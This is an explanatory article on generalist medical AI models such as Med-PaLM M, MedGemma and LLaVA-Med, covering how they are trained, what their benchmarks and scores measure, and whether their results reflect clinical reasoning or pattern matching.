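# Generalist medical AI models: does tuning on many tasks give clinical reasoning or better pattern matching?

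## What is a generalist medical model, and what would count as clinical reasoning?

A generalist medical model is a single AI model tuned on many medical tasks and several types of data. It uses the same weights (the numbers learned in training) for exam questions, X-rays and written reports. Google's Med-PaLM M was the first prominent example, and *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (2024) presents a benchmark of 14 tasks for such systems, including medical question answering and mammogram interpretation. Medical models have since done well on exam-style tests, which has revived a question researchers once asked about doctors, whether good performance comes from clinical reasoning or from matching familiar patterns.

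### Three kinds of model

A generalist medical model is usually compared with one of two alternatives. The first is a task-specific model, built for a single medical job. *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence* (Moor, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a chest X-ray model trained on images labelled as showing pneumonia or not. It can only detect pneumonia, so it cannot write the radiologist's report on the same X-ray. By then, the US Food and Drug Administration had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of which covered one or two narrow tasks.

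The other alternative is a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, which nobody tuned specifically for medicine. It can still do medical work because its training text includes a great deal of medicine. ChatGPT was already reaching passing scores on the US medical licensing examination when Moor and colleagues wrote.

Authors use the word "generalist" in two senses. Moor and colleagues mean a model with broad uses inside medicine. Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, use it only for models that learned from general-domain data, and they class LLaVA-Med, which was tuned on biomedical images and text, as a "domain" model. "Specialist" also has two senses. It often means a task-specific model, but Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities*, contrast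 "medical specialist" models with general ones, so a broad medical model can count as a specialist. A claim that generalists beat specialists can therefore mean that a broad medical model beat single-task models, or that a model with no medical tuning beat the medical ones.

A generalist medical model starts as a base model, which is the model before medical tuning. The base model has already been pretrained to predict the next word in huge amounts of unlabelled text. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the further training developers can add. In continued pretraining, the model keeps learning to predict the next word, now in medical text. In instruction tuning, it is trained on many tasks, each written as an instruction with its desired answer. For example, the instruction might be to describe an X-ray, and the answer would be a radiologist's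 description.

Most systems that handle images are vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. A vision encoder turns the image into numbers, and an adapter converts those numbers into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then generates an answer from the image and question together. This design means the language model can produce a fluent, plausible answer even if the image contributed nothing to it.

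Developers measure performance on a test set, which contains cases with known answers that they keep out of training. A benchmark is a test set, or a bundle of them, that many groups share. Testing is zero-shot when the model has had no training examples of the task, though it may have trained on other material about the same subject. CheXzero, an early model that Moor and colleagues cite, learned from chest X-rays and the written reports that accompanied them, and it detects dozens of diseases without having trained on images labelled with those diseases.

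### What the 2023 proposal promised

In an April 2023 *Nature* article, Moor and colleagues proposed a class of model that did not yet exist, which they called generalist medical AI. They expected it to largely replace task-specific models.

Part of the promise was that a clinician could set a new task in ordinary language, such as asking how thick the gallbladder wall is on an ultrasound scan, and the model would do it without retraining. If the task involved something unfamiliar, a few examples in the request would be enough. A hospital with a brand-new scanner could give the model a small set of its images, whereas a conventional model would need a whole new dataset. The model would also accept any mix of images, laboratory results, health records and genetic data, and produce text, annotated pictures or both.

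Moor and colleagues' more ambitious idea was that a generalist model would represent medical knowledge formally and use it to reason through tasks it had never seen. They argued that conventional medical models rely solely on statistical associations between input features and the prediction target, with no background knowledge of how disease works. In their example, a model assisting in surgery encounters its first aortoduodenal fistula, an abnormal connection between the body's main artery and the small intestine. The model would detect a large vessel in the video, work out where in the body the camera is, consider which structures lie nearby, and so reach the diagnosis. They also expected such a model to manage with little data on one problem by drawing on related ones. When training on one task improves performance on another, researchers call it positive transfer.

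The flexibility has been easier to build than the medical knowledge. The proposal suggested supplying that knowledge through knowledge graphs (explicit maps of medical concepts and how they relate) and databases that the model would consult. In their survey, Ren and colleagues count looking things up as one of seven families of method, and they discuss knowledge graphs mainly as a source of better training examples. Most of what a current medical model has learned is stored in its weights, and nobody can read it from them as a set of medical facts and rules. Experiments are needed to determine whether those weights hold more than statistical associations.

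Breadth makes the experiments harder. A developer can validate a tumour detector on tumours, but Moor and colleagues conceded that nobody can anticipate every way a model might fail if users are free to invent its tasks. They also warned that any flaw in the shared model would spread to every application built on it.

### How doctors reason

*How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research* (Schmidt and Mamede, 2020) describes studies from the 1970s in which researchers watched physicians and medical students think aloud while examining standardized patients, people who portray a set case. The physicians formed one or a few diagnostic hypotheses early in the encounter, then gathered information to confirm or refute them. Students did the same, but the experts had better hypotheses. A doctor's success on one case also did not predict success on the next, even within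 the same specialty, which is hard to reconcile with a general reasoning skill that a person either has or lacks.

Some doubted that clinicians' diagnostic hypotheses were really hypotheses. In 1985 Christine McGuire, quoted in *Problem solving skills versus knowledge acquisition*, noted that diagnoses were said to "pop" into the clinician's head within moments, and she thought this was closer to pattern-matching. Critics now make the same charge against AI models.

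The theory that followed accepted much of this criticism. Schmidt, Norman and Boshuizen (1990), in *A Cognitive Perspective on Medical Expertise*, proposed that expertise depends more on stored descriptions of typical and actual patients, which they called illness scripts, than on superior reasoning or deep knowledge of disease mechanisms. Scripts contain little about physiological causes and a lot about how a disease presents and who gets it. Students without clinical experience, by contrast, reason from mechanisms. *Thirty years of illness scripts* (Custers, 2015) traces the idea's entry into medicine to early attempts to build AI systems for diagnosis.

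*Using script theory to cultivate illness script formation and clinical reasoning* (Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues, 2015) gives an example of how a doctor uses a script. A young woman comes in clutching the left side of her head and says the pain "started slowly". This activates the doctor's migraine script, mostly below conscious awareness, and the doctor expects severe, pulsating pain and sensitivity to light. If her answers fit, the diagnosis is quick and nearly effortless. If she also has a fever, a competing script for brain abscess becomes active, and the doctor has to slow down, look for findings that would distinguish the two conditions, and weigh them.

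Dual-process theory distinguishes System 1 thinking, which is fast and intuitive, from System 2 thinking, which is slower and analytical. *A universal model of diagnostic reasoning* (2009) applies this theory to diagnosis. System 1 can work very well. Schmidt and Mamede cite experiments in which radiologists detected abnormalities in medical images with around 70 percent accuracy after a fifth of a second. In *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis* (2002), Elstein and Schwarz write that doctors can solve easy cases by recognising the pattern, but need to generate and test hypotheses systematically for difficult ones. Which cases are easy depends on what the doctor knows.

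Norman (2009) reviewed the clinical studies and found the fast and slow modes of reasoning equally effective, with the fast mode, System 1, no more prone to bias or error. Norman, Pelaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, trace errors in both modes to missing knowledge. They also regard the modes as a product of what kind of knowledge the doctor retrieves, not as independent processes, though this claim is more contested than the rest. On any of these accounts, an expert who recognises pneumonia at a glance is practising clinical reasoning through pattern recognition. Showing that an AI model matches patterns is therefore not enough to show that it falls short of a doctor. That depends on whether the patterns are medically the right ones, and on what the model does when a finding does not fit.

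Recent work on AI often describes doctors' hypothesis testing in terms from logic. Ren and colleagues describe medical reasoning as a cycle of abduction, deduction and induction. Abduction generates plausible diagnoses from the first findings. Deduction predicts what else should be present if a diagnosis is correct, or picks a test that would distinguish two diagnoses. Induction combines the accumulated evidence to reach the most probable diagnosis.

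Researchers don't use these labels consistently, though. Peng and colleagues define induction as drawing a general rule from many cases, and they count predicting a patient's length of stay from patterns in clinical data as inductive reasoning, so under their definition finding patterns is reasoning. Their example of abduction goes from a known infection to a probable fever, whereas a doctor at the bedside sees the fever and wants to find the cause. Readers therefore learn little from a model's success on a task labelled "abductive" until they check what the task required.

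### Five tests

Suppose a patient has had a fever and a cough for four days, and the chest X-ray shows a white patch low in the right lung. Two models are given the symptoms and the X-ray and asked for a diagnosis based on the X-ray. Both answer pneumonia. The first model uses only the words, because fever and cough usually appeared with "pneumonia" in its training data. The second uses the patch together with the fever. If nearly all the test patients with fever and cough have pneumonia, the two models will score nearly the same. The first model relies on a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the right answer in a test but is not the medical evidence the question is about.

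Accuracy cannot tell these models apart. Five observable tests can help:

1. *Use of evidence.* The answer depends on the evidence that the question is about.
2. *Stability.* The answer holds when something medically irrelevant changes.
3. *Responsiveness.* The answer moves when a medically relevant finding changes.
4. *Transfer.* The skill carries over to new tasks.
5. *Faithfulness.* The explanation matches what in fact produced the answer.

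Responsiveness separates the two models most directly. Swap the film for one that shows clear lungs and leave the words alone. The model that relied on the words still answers pneumonia; the other should now favour something like bronchitis. Bayes's theorem, which Elstein and Schwarz give as the standard for revising a diagnosis, fixes how far an opinion ought to move:

post-test odds = pretest odds × likelihood ratio

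The likelihood ratio is the probability of a finding in patients who have the disease, divided by its probability in patients who do not. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fever and cough alone put the probability of pneumonia at 40 percent, which is odds of 2 to 3. A white patch on the film, with a likelihood ratio of 6, raises the odds to 4 to 1, or 80 percent. A clear film, with a ratio of 0.2, lowers the probability to about 12 percent. A model that gives the same probability of pneumonia with either film is in effect using a ratio of 1, which means the film carries no information. Elstein and Schwarz report that doctors also tend to revise their opinions less than the theorem implies.

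In a harder variant, the white patch stays the same, but the patient is now a heavy smoker with no fever and three months of weight loss, so lung cancer becomes a serious possibility. A model that has learned only a single link from white patch to pneumonia passes the film swap but fails this test. A model with enough learned associations might pass both, much as an expert with many illness scripts does. The difference between association and inference would then matter little in practice for this kind of case.

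Removing the film tests whether a model uses the evidence in it. The degree to which an answer depends on what the image shows is called visual grounding. One correct answer without the film proves little, since fever and cough already suggest pneumonia. But if accuracy over a whole test set barely falls without the images, the test was not measuring image reading.

An experimenter could test stability by reordering the options in a multiple-choice question, replacing the wrong options, or changing the patient's job where it has no bearing on the disease. Perfect stability is too high a standard if models are being compared with doctors. Schmidt and Mamede cite an experiment in which doctors' diagnoses were affected when a patient resembled an earlier case in a diagnostically irrelevant way, such as having the same occupation. Elstein and Schwarz report a similar effect for the location of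 a skin rash, even where location should not matter.

The 2023 proposal's boldest promise was that a model could transfer its skills to new tasks. For example, a user could ask a model that had diagnosed pneumonia whether the affected patch of lung had shrunk since last week's X-ray, even though it was never trained to make that comparison. Uneven results would be hard to interpret, because doctors' skill also varies from case to case. Success across many tasks that were really new would be much better evidence of clinical reasoning, since an association specific to one task is of little use on another.

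A chain of thought, the step-by-step text that many models write before or with an answer, is faithful if it accurately describes how the model reached that answer. The model that relied on the words "fever" and "cough" can still write that the patch in the right lung indicates pneumonia, which is medically sound but not how it reached its answer. Mehmood and colleagues caution that generated rationales do not by themselves demonstrate faithful reasoning. If scripts become active below awareness, as Lubarsky and colleagues hold, doctors also have limited access to their own reasoning, and their explanations may also be partly reconstructions. With a model, however, an experimenter can test the explanation by changing the input. If the answer depended on the patch, erasing the patch from the image should change the answer.

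## How is one model trained to do many medical tasks?

What a model is rewarded for in training partly determines whether it learns to rely on an X-ray or on the text beside it. Med-PaLM M is a useful example because *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* describes its data, prompts and mixing ratios in detail. Later developers changed the training method, and some of their changes affect whether a model needs the image to answer correctly.

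### How Google built Med-PaLM M

Med-PaLM M started from two general-purpose models. One was PaLM, a language model that Google trained on 780 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from web pages, books, news, source code and social media. The other was a Vision Transformer, a vision encoder trained to classify about 4 billion images. Google had already combined the two in PaLM-E, which it first developed for robotics.

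PaLM-E converts each picture into 256 vectors (lists of numbers), each of which takes one place among the words of the prompt. The language model generates its answer from this mixed sequence, one token at a time.

The researchers tuned models of three sizes. The smallest has 12 billion parameters (individual weights), with 8 billion in the language model and 4 billion in the encoder. The middle one has 84 billion, with 62 billion in the language model and 22 billion in the encoder. The largest has 562 billion, with 540 billion in the language model and the same 22 billion in the encoder. The researchers suspect that image classification stopped improving at the largest size because the encoder did not grow.

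They shrank every image to 224 by 224 pixels, padding it where needed to keep its proportions. A full mammogram has millions of pixels, so this step discards most of the fine detail before training.

All the tasks then had to fit one format, with text and usually one image as input and text as output. For classification, Med-PaLM M receives the possible labels as options in a multiple-choice question and writes out its answer, whereas a conventional classifier has a fixed output for each disease. To produce a chest X-ray report, it receives the image, the viewing angle and the reason for the examination, and writes the "findings" section.

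Genomic variant calling took more work to fit. A sequencing machine reads DNA in short pieces, and software lines these up against a reference genome. The task is to decide whether a person carries zero, one or two copies of a given variant. Google's DeepVariant software draws the lined-up pieces as an image with six layers, including one for the DNA letters and one for where they differ from the reference. The vision encoder accepts only three colour channels, so the researchers stacked three of the layers above the other three and padded the result to the standard size. This made the task an image classification problem with three classes. It counts towards the total number of medical tasks, but a model can learn it without learning anything about disease.

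The researchers trained the model on all of these tasks at once and updated every weight in both the encoder and the language model. The finished model needs no further tuning for any of these tasks.

### What is in MultiMedBench

The training and test cases both come from MultiMedBench, a collection of more than 1 million samples covering 14 tasks, which the researchers assembled from 12 public datasets. The last column of the table gives each task's share of the examples in the training mixture.

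| Task | Dataset | Training examples | Share of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| US licensing-exam questions | MedQA | 10,178 | 3.13% |
| Indian entrance-exam questions | MedMCQA | 182,822 | 6.25% |
| Questions on biomedical papers | PubMedQA | none (test only) | none |
| Summarising CT and MRI reports | MIMIC-III | 58,405 | 3.13% |
| Questions about radiology images | VQA-RAD | 1,797 | 0.15% |
| Questions about radiology images | Slake-VQA | 9,849 | 2.64% |
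| Questions about pathology images | Path-VQA | 19,755 | 1.90% |
| Writing chest X-ray reports | MIMIC-CXR | 353,542 | 59.90% |
| Detecting conditions on chest X-rays | MIMIC-CXR | drawn from the same X-rays | 11.98% |
| Classifying skin lesions | PAD-UFES-20 | about 1,840 | 6.25% |
| Grading mammograms | VinDr-Mammo | 16,000 | 1.56% |
| Classifying breast masses | CBIS-DDSM | 1,318 | 1.56% with the next row |
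| Classifying breast calcifications | CBIS-DDSM | 1,544 | see above |
| Genomic variant calling | PrecisionFDA Truth Challenge V2 | 197,038 | 1.56% |

Med-PaLM M learned a dozen tasks besides reading chest X-rays, but one dataset of chest X-rays supplies about 72 percent of its training mixture.

The researchers describe the shares as approximately proportional to the size of each dataset, but the skin-lesion photographs have the same share as the Indian exam questions, even though there are about a hundred times as many questions. Each photograph therefore came up about a hundred times as often as each question, which made the photographs easier to memorise. The researchers rotated the photographs or changed their contrast during training, which should have reduced that risk.

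Some tasks are narrower than their names suggest. For breast masses and calcifications, the model receives a patch cropped around the abnormality, so it never has to find one. For the X-ray conditions, software extracts the labels from the radiologist's report, and the researchers counted "uncertain" as "no". A model can score well by predicting the findings in the report, even where a second radiologist would disagree.

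The test cases come from the same datasets as the training cases and use the same prompt format, so the main scores mostly measure how well the model handles cases like those it was trained on. The training and test sets also sometimes overlap. In VQA-RAD, some images appear in both halves of the official split, which the Med-PaLM M team used. *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), which describes a later Google model, uses a different split to avoid this overlap. Google also dropped Path-VQA from that model's training data because it had doubts about the dataset's quality.

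### One prompt, and what training rewards

Most of the image tasks used a prompt with one worked example. The skin-lesion prompt is reworded below, with short explanations of three of the options.

> You are a dermatology assistant. Use the patient's history to put each skin lesion in its most likely class. The worked example has a text placeholder instead of a photograph, followed by that patient's history, the question, the same six options as the new case, and the answer, basal cell carcinoma. The new case includes the actual photograph. The patient is 39 and has a raised lesion on the neck that has grown but does not itch and has not bled. Gender, smoking, drinking, family history of skin cancer or any other cancer, skin type and the lesion's two diameters are unknown. What is the most likely diagnosis? (A) nevus, an ordinary mole; (B) basal cell carcinoma; (C) squamous cell carcinoma;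 (D) actinic keratosis, a patch of sun damage; (E) seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth; (F) melanoma.

The placeholder saves computing time and avoids possible interference between two images. With it, the worked example shows the model the format of an answer, but not what a basal cell carcinoma looks like. Exam questions came with two worked examples, while report summaries, cropped mammogram patches and genomic images came with none.

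During training, the model's output is compared with the diagnosis in the dataset, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that diagnosis more probable. *Med-Agentic* (2026), which describes a newer medical model, gives the standard rule, under which only the tokens of the target answer count. For a single diagnosis it comes to this:

loss = −ln(probability the model gave to the correct answer)

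Training adjusts the model to make the loss small. If the model gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.5, the loss is 0.69, and at 0.9 it is 0.11. For a longer answer, the losses of its tokens add up.

The rule does not depend on how the model arrived at the probability. In the skin-lesion dataset, about 36 percent of the lesions are basal cell carcinomas and only 2 percent are melanomas. A model that gives all six options equal probability has an average loss of 1.79. If it learns only how common each diagnosis is, the loss falls to 1.50 without the model using the photograph or the history. The loss can fall further if the model learns which diagnoses go with a lesion that bleeds or a patient of a certain age. Using the photograph reduces the loss only if it improves on the predictions the model can already make from this other information.

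Training therefore rewards using the image only to the extent that it improves accuracy beyond what the text alone allows. The image probably adds a lot for skin lesions, but it may add very little when a question's wording nearly gives away the answer. In that case, training does little to teach the model the visual evidence.

Training on this prompt also ignores other things a doctor would care about. The target is only a diagnosis, so the model gets no credit for sound reasoning. It has no option to say that the history contains too little information. The penalty for mistaking a melanoma for a mole is the same as for mistaking a harmless keratosis for one, provided the model gave the correct answer the same probability in both cases.

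With X-ray reports, the rule can reward statements that the image cannot support. Radiologists often compare a film with an earlier one, and the worked example in the published report-writing prompt begins with such a comparison, which found no relevant change. Med-PaLM M was trained on one image at a time, without the earlier film, but reproducing the comparison still lowered its loss. Some of its reports referred to earlier studies it had never received, which the researchers attributed to the training data. To address this, Google later removed mentions of change over time from the X-ray reports used in pretraining, according to *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026).

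### What other developers changed

BiomedGPT, which also appeared in 2023, is far smaller than Med-PaLM M, with at most 182 million parameters in its original versions. Its developers pretrained it on medical images, research literature and clinical notes by having it predict text and fill in hidden parts of images. They then tuned the pretrained model separately for each task. *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* contrasts this approach with Med-PaLM M, which uses the same final weights for all its tasks.

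LLaVA-Med, another 2023 model, instead used instructions that GPT-4 wrote, in the form of questions and answers about figures and captions from biomedical papers. *LLaVA-Med* (2023) specifies a language-only GPT-4, which received text but not the figures. This method produces varied instructions cheaply, without paying clinicians. But a caption can mention things that the figure does not show, such as the patient's history, and a question based on them rewards the model for guessing well.

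*Vision-Language Models for Medical Report Generation and Visual Question Answering* (2024), a review, describes how developers trained LLaVA-Med in two stages, starting from a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA, a general vision-language model. In the first stage, the model learned to produce the captions of 600,000 images, and the developers updated only the adapter. In the second, it trained on questions and answers about 60,000 images, and they updated the language model's weights as well. The developers acknowledged that LLaVA-Med was prone to hallucination (making false statements) and weak at in-depth reasoning.

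Training in stages has since become standard for large vision-language models, according to *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a radiology model. Its developers found that a separate captioning task, which helps general-purpose models, made no difference in radiology.

Google's next system, Med-Gemini (2024), replaced PaLM-E with Gemini, a stronger general-purpose model whose size Google has not published. It used larger images, at 768 by 768 pixels, and added 3D scans. Unlike Med-PaLM M, which used a single set of weights for all its tasks, Med-Gemini is a family of models tuned separately for 2D images, 3D scans and genetic risk.

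MedGemma followed in 2025, with weights that anyone can download. It is built on Gemma 3, a much smaller general-purpose model, and comes in versions with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters. The 4-billion version went through three stages:

1. Google first tuned the vision encoder alone on more than 33 million pairs of medical images and text, so that it would register subtle differences between medical images. To preserve the encoder's general ability, medical data made up only 2 percent of the mixture.
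2. It then retrained the language model to work with the altered encoder, with medical images at 10 percent of the mixture.
3. In the last stage it used distillation and reinforcement learning. In distillation, a small model learns to reproduce the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to each possible next token. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and a scoring rule rewards the better ones.

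The original 27-billion-parameter version handled only text and went through just the last training stage. Its distillation data included medical exam questions and 200,000 questions generated by the teacher model. For images, Google used reinforcement learning in this stage because it generalized to new cases better than training the model to copy reference answers.

MedGemma takes in images at 896 by 896 pixels, sixteen times as many pixels as in Med-PaLM M. Its training data are varied, but the amount of each kind is very uneven. About 98 percent of the medical image-text pairs used for the encoder are small patches of pathology slides. The remaining 635,000 pairs cover everything else, from X-rays to eye photographs.

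Alibaba released Lingshu in June 2025 in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters, both built on its Qwen2.5-VL models. Its developers gathered about 5 million medical examples, roughly a quarter of them synthetic. They trained first on short captions, then on more detailed image descriptions, then on instructions, and finally experimented with reinforcement learning on questions whose answers a program can check. Lingshu relies more than MedGemma on collected and generated instruction data, and less on a specially prepared encoder.

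Google kept MedGemma 1.5 at 4 billion parameters and did not change the medical encoder. It mainly added new training data for the language model: about 606,000 chest X-rays from India, 283,000 CT examples, 168,000 MRI examples and 336,000 whole pathology slides, along with laboratory reports and health records. It also trained extra teacher models on CT, MRI and pathology for the small model to learn from.

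The encoder can process only 2D images, so Google turns a 3D scan into a sequence of up to 85 slices. For CT, the three colour channels carry three ranges of X-ray density. One shows overall outlines, another shows soft tissue, and the third shows the small differences that reveal bleeding in the brain. The encoder processes each slice separately, and the language model has to relate them to one another.

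The software divides a pathology slide into patches and gives the model at most 126, picked at random if the slide has more tissue than that. A small tumour can therefore be left out of the input while the pathologist's diagnosis of it remains the target, and training again rewards the model for an answer it had no evidence for. Reinforcement learning on these slides scored the output by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the wording matches the pathologist's text in the same order. Google used the same measure to test the model on slides, so part of the model's large gain there may come from learning how these pathologists phrase a diagnosis.

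Some newer training methods reward the use of evidence more directly. MedGemma 1.5 was trained on about 40,000 chest X-ray examples with boxes marking where things are. *Med-Agentic* includes nearly 104,000 examples in which the model must locate the region that supports an abnormal finding. The location is part of the target in these examples, so a plausible diagnosis is not enough. But a model can learn to draw a good box when asked and still base its diagnosis on something else.

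*Intern-Med* (2026) first tunes a general-purpose model on a broad range of medicine, then trains several specialist models from the result. Its developers argue that the specialists are easier to compare and combine because they all start from the same model.

### Adapters and tools

*Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* also mentions two alternatives to retraining one large model on everything. These may suit developers with less data or computing power.

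The first is to freeze the encoders, leaving their weights unchanged, and train only the adapters. This needs less medical data and preserves the original models' abilities, but an adapter cannot restore information the encoder has lost. If a frozen encoder produces the same numbers for a clear lung and one with a faint shadow, no later layer can distinguish them. Many recipes therefore freeze the encoders for only part of the training. *ClinFusion* (2026) describes a model with several vision encoders. Training starts with the language model and the original encoders frozen. The developers later tune the whole model, first on flat images and then on flat and 3D images together.

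The second alternative is a language model that calls other programs as tools. When asked about an X-ray, it could send the image to a dedicated pneumonia detector and base its answer on the result. A hospital could validate the detector separately, and an experimenter could change the detector's output to see whether the final answer changes. However, the detector learns nothing from the other tasks, so this design gives up much of the positive transfer that generalist models are supposed to provide. The language model can also call the wrong tool or ignore a tool's output.

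*Evidence-Grounded AI for Musculoskeletal Care* (2026) describes how developers trained OrthoPilot, a model with 32 billion parameters, to do many medical tasks. The first of five training stages adds general medical knowledge from more than 10 billion tokens of text. The model uses tools only in the last two stages, which train it to gather evidence over many steps of a patient's care.

Google announced MedGemma 2, the newest version of its generalist medical model, on 3 December 2026 and called it the company's most advanced open model for health (Mohta and Golden, 2026, *Introducing MedGemma 2*). It is built on Gemma 4. The larger version has 25.2 billion parameters but uses only 3.8 billion of them for each token, and the smaller version runs on a phone (Faisal, 2026, *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*). The training data now include ultrasound, heart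 tracings and surgical video, according to the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 (2026, *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行*).

MedGemma 2 can request a patient's earlier test results from a hospital database and cite passages from guidelines that a developer supplies. To calculate a value such as kidney function, it can write a short program for a separate system to run. The program does the arithmetic, but the model still has to choose the right formula and values from the record. A test that records only the final number cannot show whether a mistake came from the model's choices or from the program.

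## Does one model for many tasks beat models built for a single task?

The abstract of *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* describes Med-PaLM M as competitive with or better than the best earlier results on every task in its benchmark. But in the body of the paper, the researchers found comparable earlier results for 12 of the 14 tasks, and Med-PaLM M beat them on only 5. In later comparisons, models built only for chest X-rays have usually written better X-ray reports than generalist medical models. These comparisons use many different scores, and a model can do well on some of them while making medical errors.

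### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of cases a model gets right. It suits exam questions, but it is misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. In the mammogram dataset used for Med-PaLM M, about two thirds of the images are graded 1, which means normal on a five-step scale of suspicion. A program that always answers "1" would be about 67 percent accurate but would never flag a suspicious mammogram.

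F1 is harder to inflate this way. It combines precision, the share of the model's positive calls that are right, with recall (which doctors call sensitivity), the share of real cases the model finds.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

When a model looks for several findings, researchers can average F1 in two ways. For example, a test set might have 90 cases of fluid around the lung and 10 fractures. A model finds 80 of the fluid cases with 20 false alarms, for an F1 of 84 percent. It finds only one fracture, with one false alarm, for an F1 of 17 percent. Micro-F1 is calculated from the pooled results for both findings and comes to 80 percent. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores and comes to 50 percent, which makes the failure on fractures easier to see. On the mammograms, the program that always answers "1" has a macro-F1 of about 16 percent. PaLM-E, the base model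 behind Med-PaLM M, scored 16.06 percent on them before medical tuning, which suggests that it gave almost every breast the same grade.

The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well a model ranks images. It is the probability that a randomly chosen image showing a condition gets a higher score for that condition than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 50 percent, and perfect ranking gives 100 percent. Macro-AUC is the average AUC over all the possible answers. Even when a model has a good AUC, a hospital still has to decide how high a score must be before acting on it.

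Written reports are harder to score, because two radiologists can describe the same X-ray in different words. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how much of the model's wording also occurs in the radiologist's report. BLEU-1 counts single words, and BLEU-4 counts runs of up to four words. Suppose the radiologist wrote "there is no pneumothorax", meaning that no air has leaked into the space around the lung, and the model writes "there is a pneumothorax". Three of the model's four words match, so BLEU-1 is 75 percent, although the meaning is the opposite. If the model instead writes "no collapsed lung", the meaning is right, but only one of the three words matches, and BLEU's penalty for short answers lowers the score to about 24 percent.

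ROUGE-L and CIDEr also compare wording, and CIDEr gives extra weight to unusual words. Mehmood and colleagues warn that models can raise all of these scores by repeating stock phrases such as "no acute cardiopulmonary process".

Two other scores compare the medical content of the two reports. For the first, a program called CheXbert records which of 14 common chest findings each report mentions as present or absent. Researchers then calculate F1 on those labels, called micro-F1-14 or macro-F1-14. This score would catch the pneumothorax error, but it doesn't cover anything outside the 14 findings. For the second, F1-RadGraph, software extracts clinical terms and the relations between them from each report, such as where an opacity is located, and measures how well the two sets agree.

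F1-RadGraph has a serious weakness too. *RadMatch* (2026) compares a fixed template, which gives the same report for every scan, with real models on four sets of CT scans. The template ranked first by F1-RadGraph on three sets and third on the fourth. It ranked last by F1 on labelled findings on both sets where the researchers calculated that score. The template uses no evidence from the scan, so a high F1-RadGraph score alone cannot show that a model has read the image.

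Researchers also use different metrics, which makes their models hard to compare. Mehmood and colleagues audited 13 studies of medical vision-language models and related systems. Four reported BLEU or ROUGE, six used labels from CheXbert or its predecessor, and none reported F1-RadGraph.

### Med-PaLM M against the best earlier results

The table gives one score for each of the 12 comparable tasks, and two for X-ray reports, where the result depends on which score is used. All figures are percentages. The "best" column gives the highest score among the three sizes of Med-PaLM M, and the last two columns give the scores of the middle and largest sizes.

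| Task | Score | Earlier best | Med-PaLM M, best | 84 billion | 562 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA exam questions | Accuracy | 86.50 | 69.68 | 46.11 | 69.68 |
| MedMCQA exam questions | Accuracy | 72.30 | 62.59 | 47.60 | 62.59 |
| PubMedQA research questions | Accuracy | 81.80 | 80.00 | 71.40 | 80.00 |
| Summarising CT and MRI reports | F1-RadGraph | 40.80 | 34.71 | 33.96 | 34.71 |
| VQA-RAD image questions | BLEU-1 | 71.03 | 71.27 | 69.38 | 71.27 |
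| Slake-VQA image questions | BLEU-1 | 78.60 | 92.70 | 92.70 | 91.64 |
| Path-VQA image questions | BLEU-1 | 70.30 | 72.27 | 70.16 | 72.27 |
| Writing chest X-ray reports | Micro-F1-14 | 44.20 | 53.56 | 53.56 | 51.60 |
| Writing chest X-ray reports | CIDEr-D | 49.50 | 26.17 | 26.17 | 25.27 |
| Detecting conditions on chest X-rays | Macro-AUC | 81.27 | 79.09 | 78.35 | 79.09 |
| Grading mammograms | Macro-AUC | 64.50 | 71.76 | 71.76 | 71.42 |
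| Classifying breast calcifications | Macro-F1 | 70.71 | 67.86 | 63.81 | 63.03 |
| Genomic variants, insertions and deletions | F1 | 99.40 | 97.04 | 97.04 | 95.46 |

Med-PaLM M's five wins all involve images: three sets of image questions, X-ray reports and mammogram grading. It lost on all four text-only tasks.

The size of the wins varies widely. Med-PaLM M leads by 14 points on Slake-VQA but by only 0.24 points on VQA-RAD, which is roughly the weight of one answer on its 451-question test set.

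For X-ray reports, Med-PaLM M beat the earlier best score on all four measures of medical content that had one, and fell short on all four measures of wording. The losses on wording matter less than they appear to. The record on CIDEr-D, one of the wording measures, was 49.50 and belonged to RGRG, a task-specific model that writes one sentence for each region of the chest. *RadMatch* checked RGRG and nine other models finding by finding on one large set of X-rays, and RGRG made the third-most unsupported claims. The earlier records also belonged to five different models, so Med-PaLM M was compared with a set of scores that no single competitor had matched.

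The paper describes the results on the remaining tasks as "competitive", which is more accurate for some than for others. The gap is 9 questions out of 500 on PubMedQA, but about 214 out of 1,273 on MedQA.

The "best" column also combines results from different sizes of the model. The MedQA score comes from the largest, the Slake-VQA score from the middle one and the calcification score from the smallest. Google's central claim was that one set of weights could do everything, so the fairer test is to use the same size for every task.

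The 84-billion-parameter model does not win on VQA-RAD, and its result on Path-VQA is mixed, 0.14 points behind on BLEU-1 and 1.11 points ahead on F1. That leaves three clear wins out of 12. The 562-billion-parameter model keeps all five wins, although it falls slightly behind on one measure of report content, micro-F1 over the five major chest findings (56.28 against 56.70). Picking the best of three sizes therefore exaggerated some margins but did not create the five wins. It also made some losses look smaller, such as the one on calcifications, where the largest model trails by almost 8 points and the best of the three sizes trails by 3.

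### How fair the comparison was

Some of the earlier results came from systems that were not strictly task-specific. Med-PaLM 2, a text-only medical language model, held the records on MedQA and the two other question sets. It had a stronger base model than Med-PaLM M and was prompted to write several answers before settling on one. The 17-point gap on MedQA is therefore weak evidence that learning many tasks lowers accuracy.

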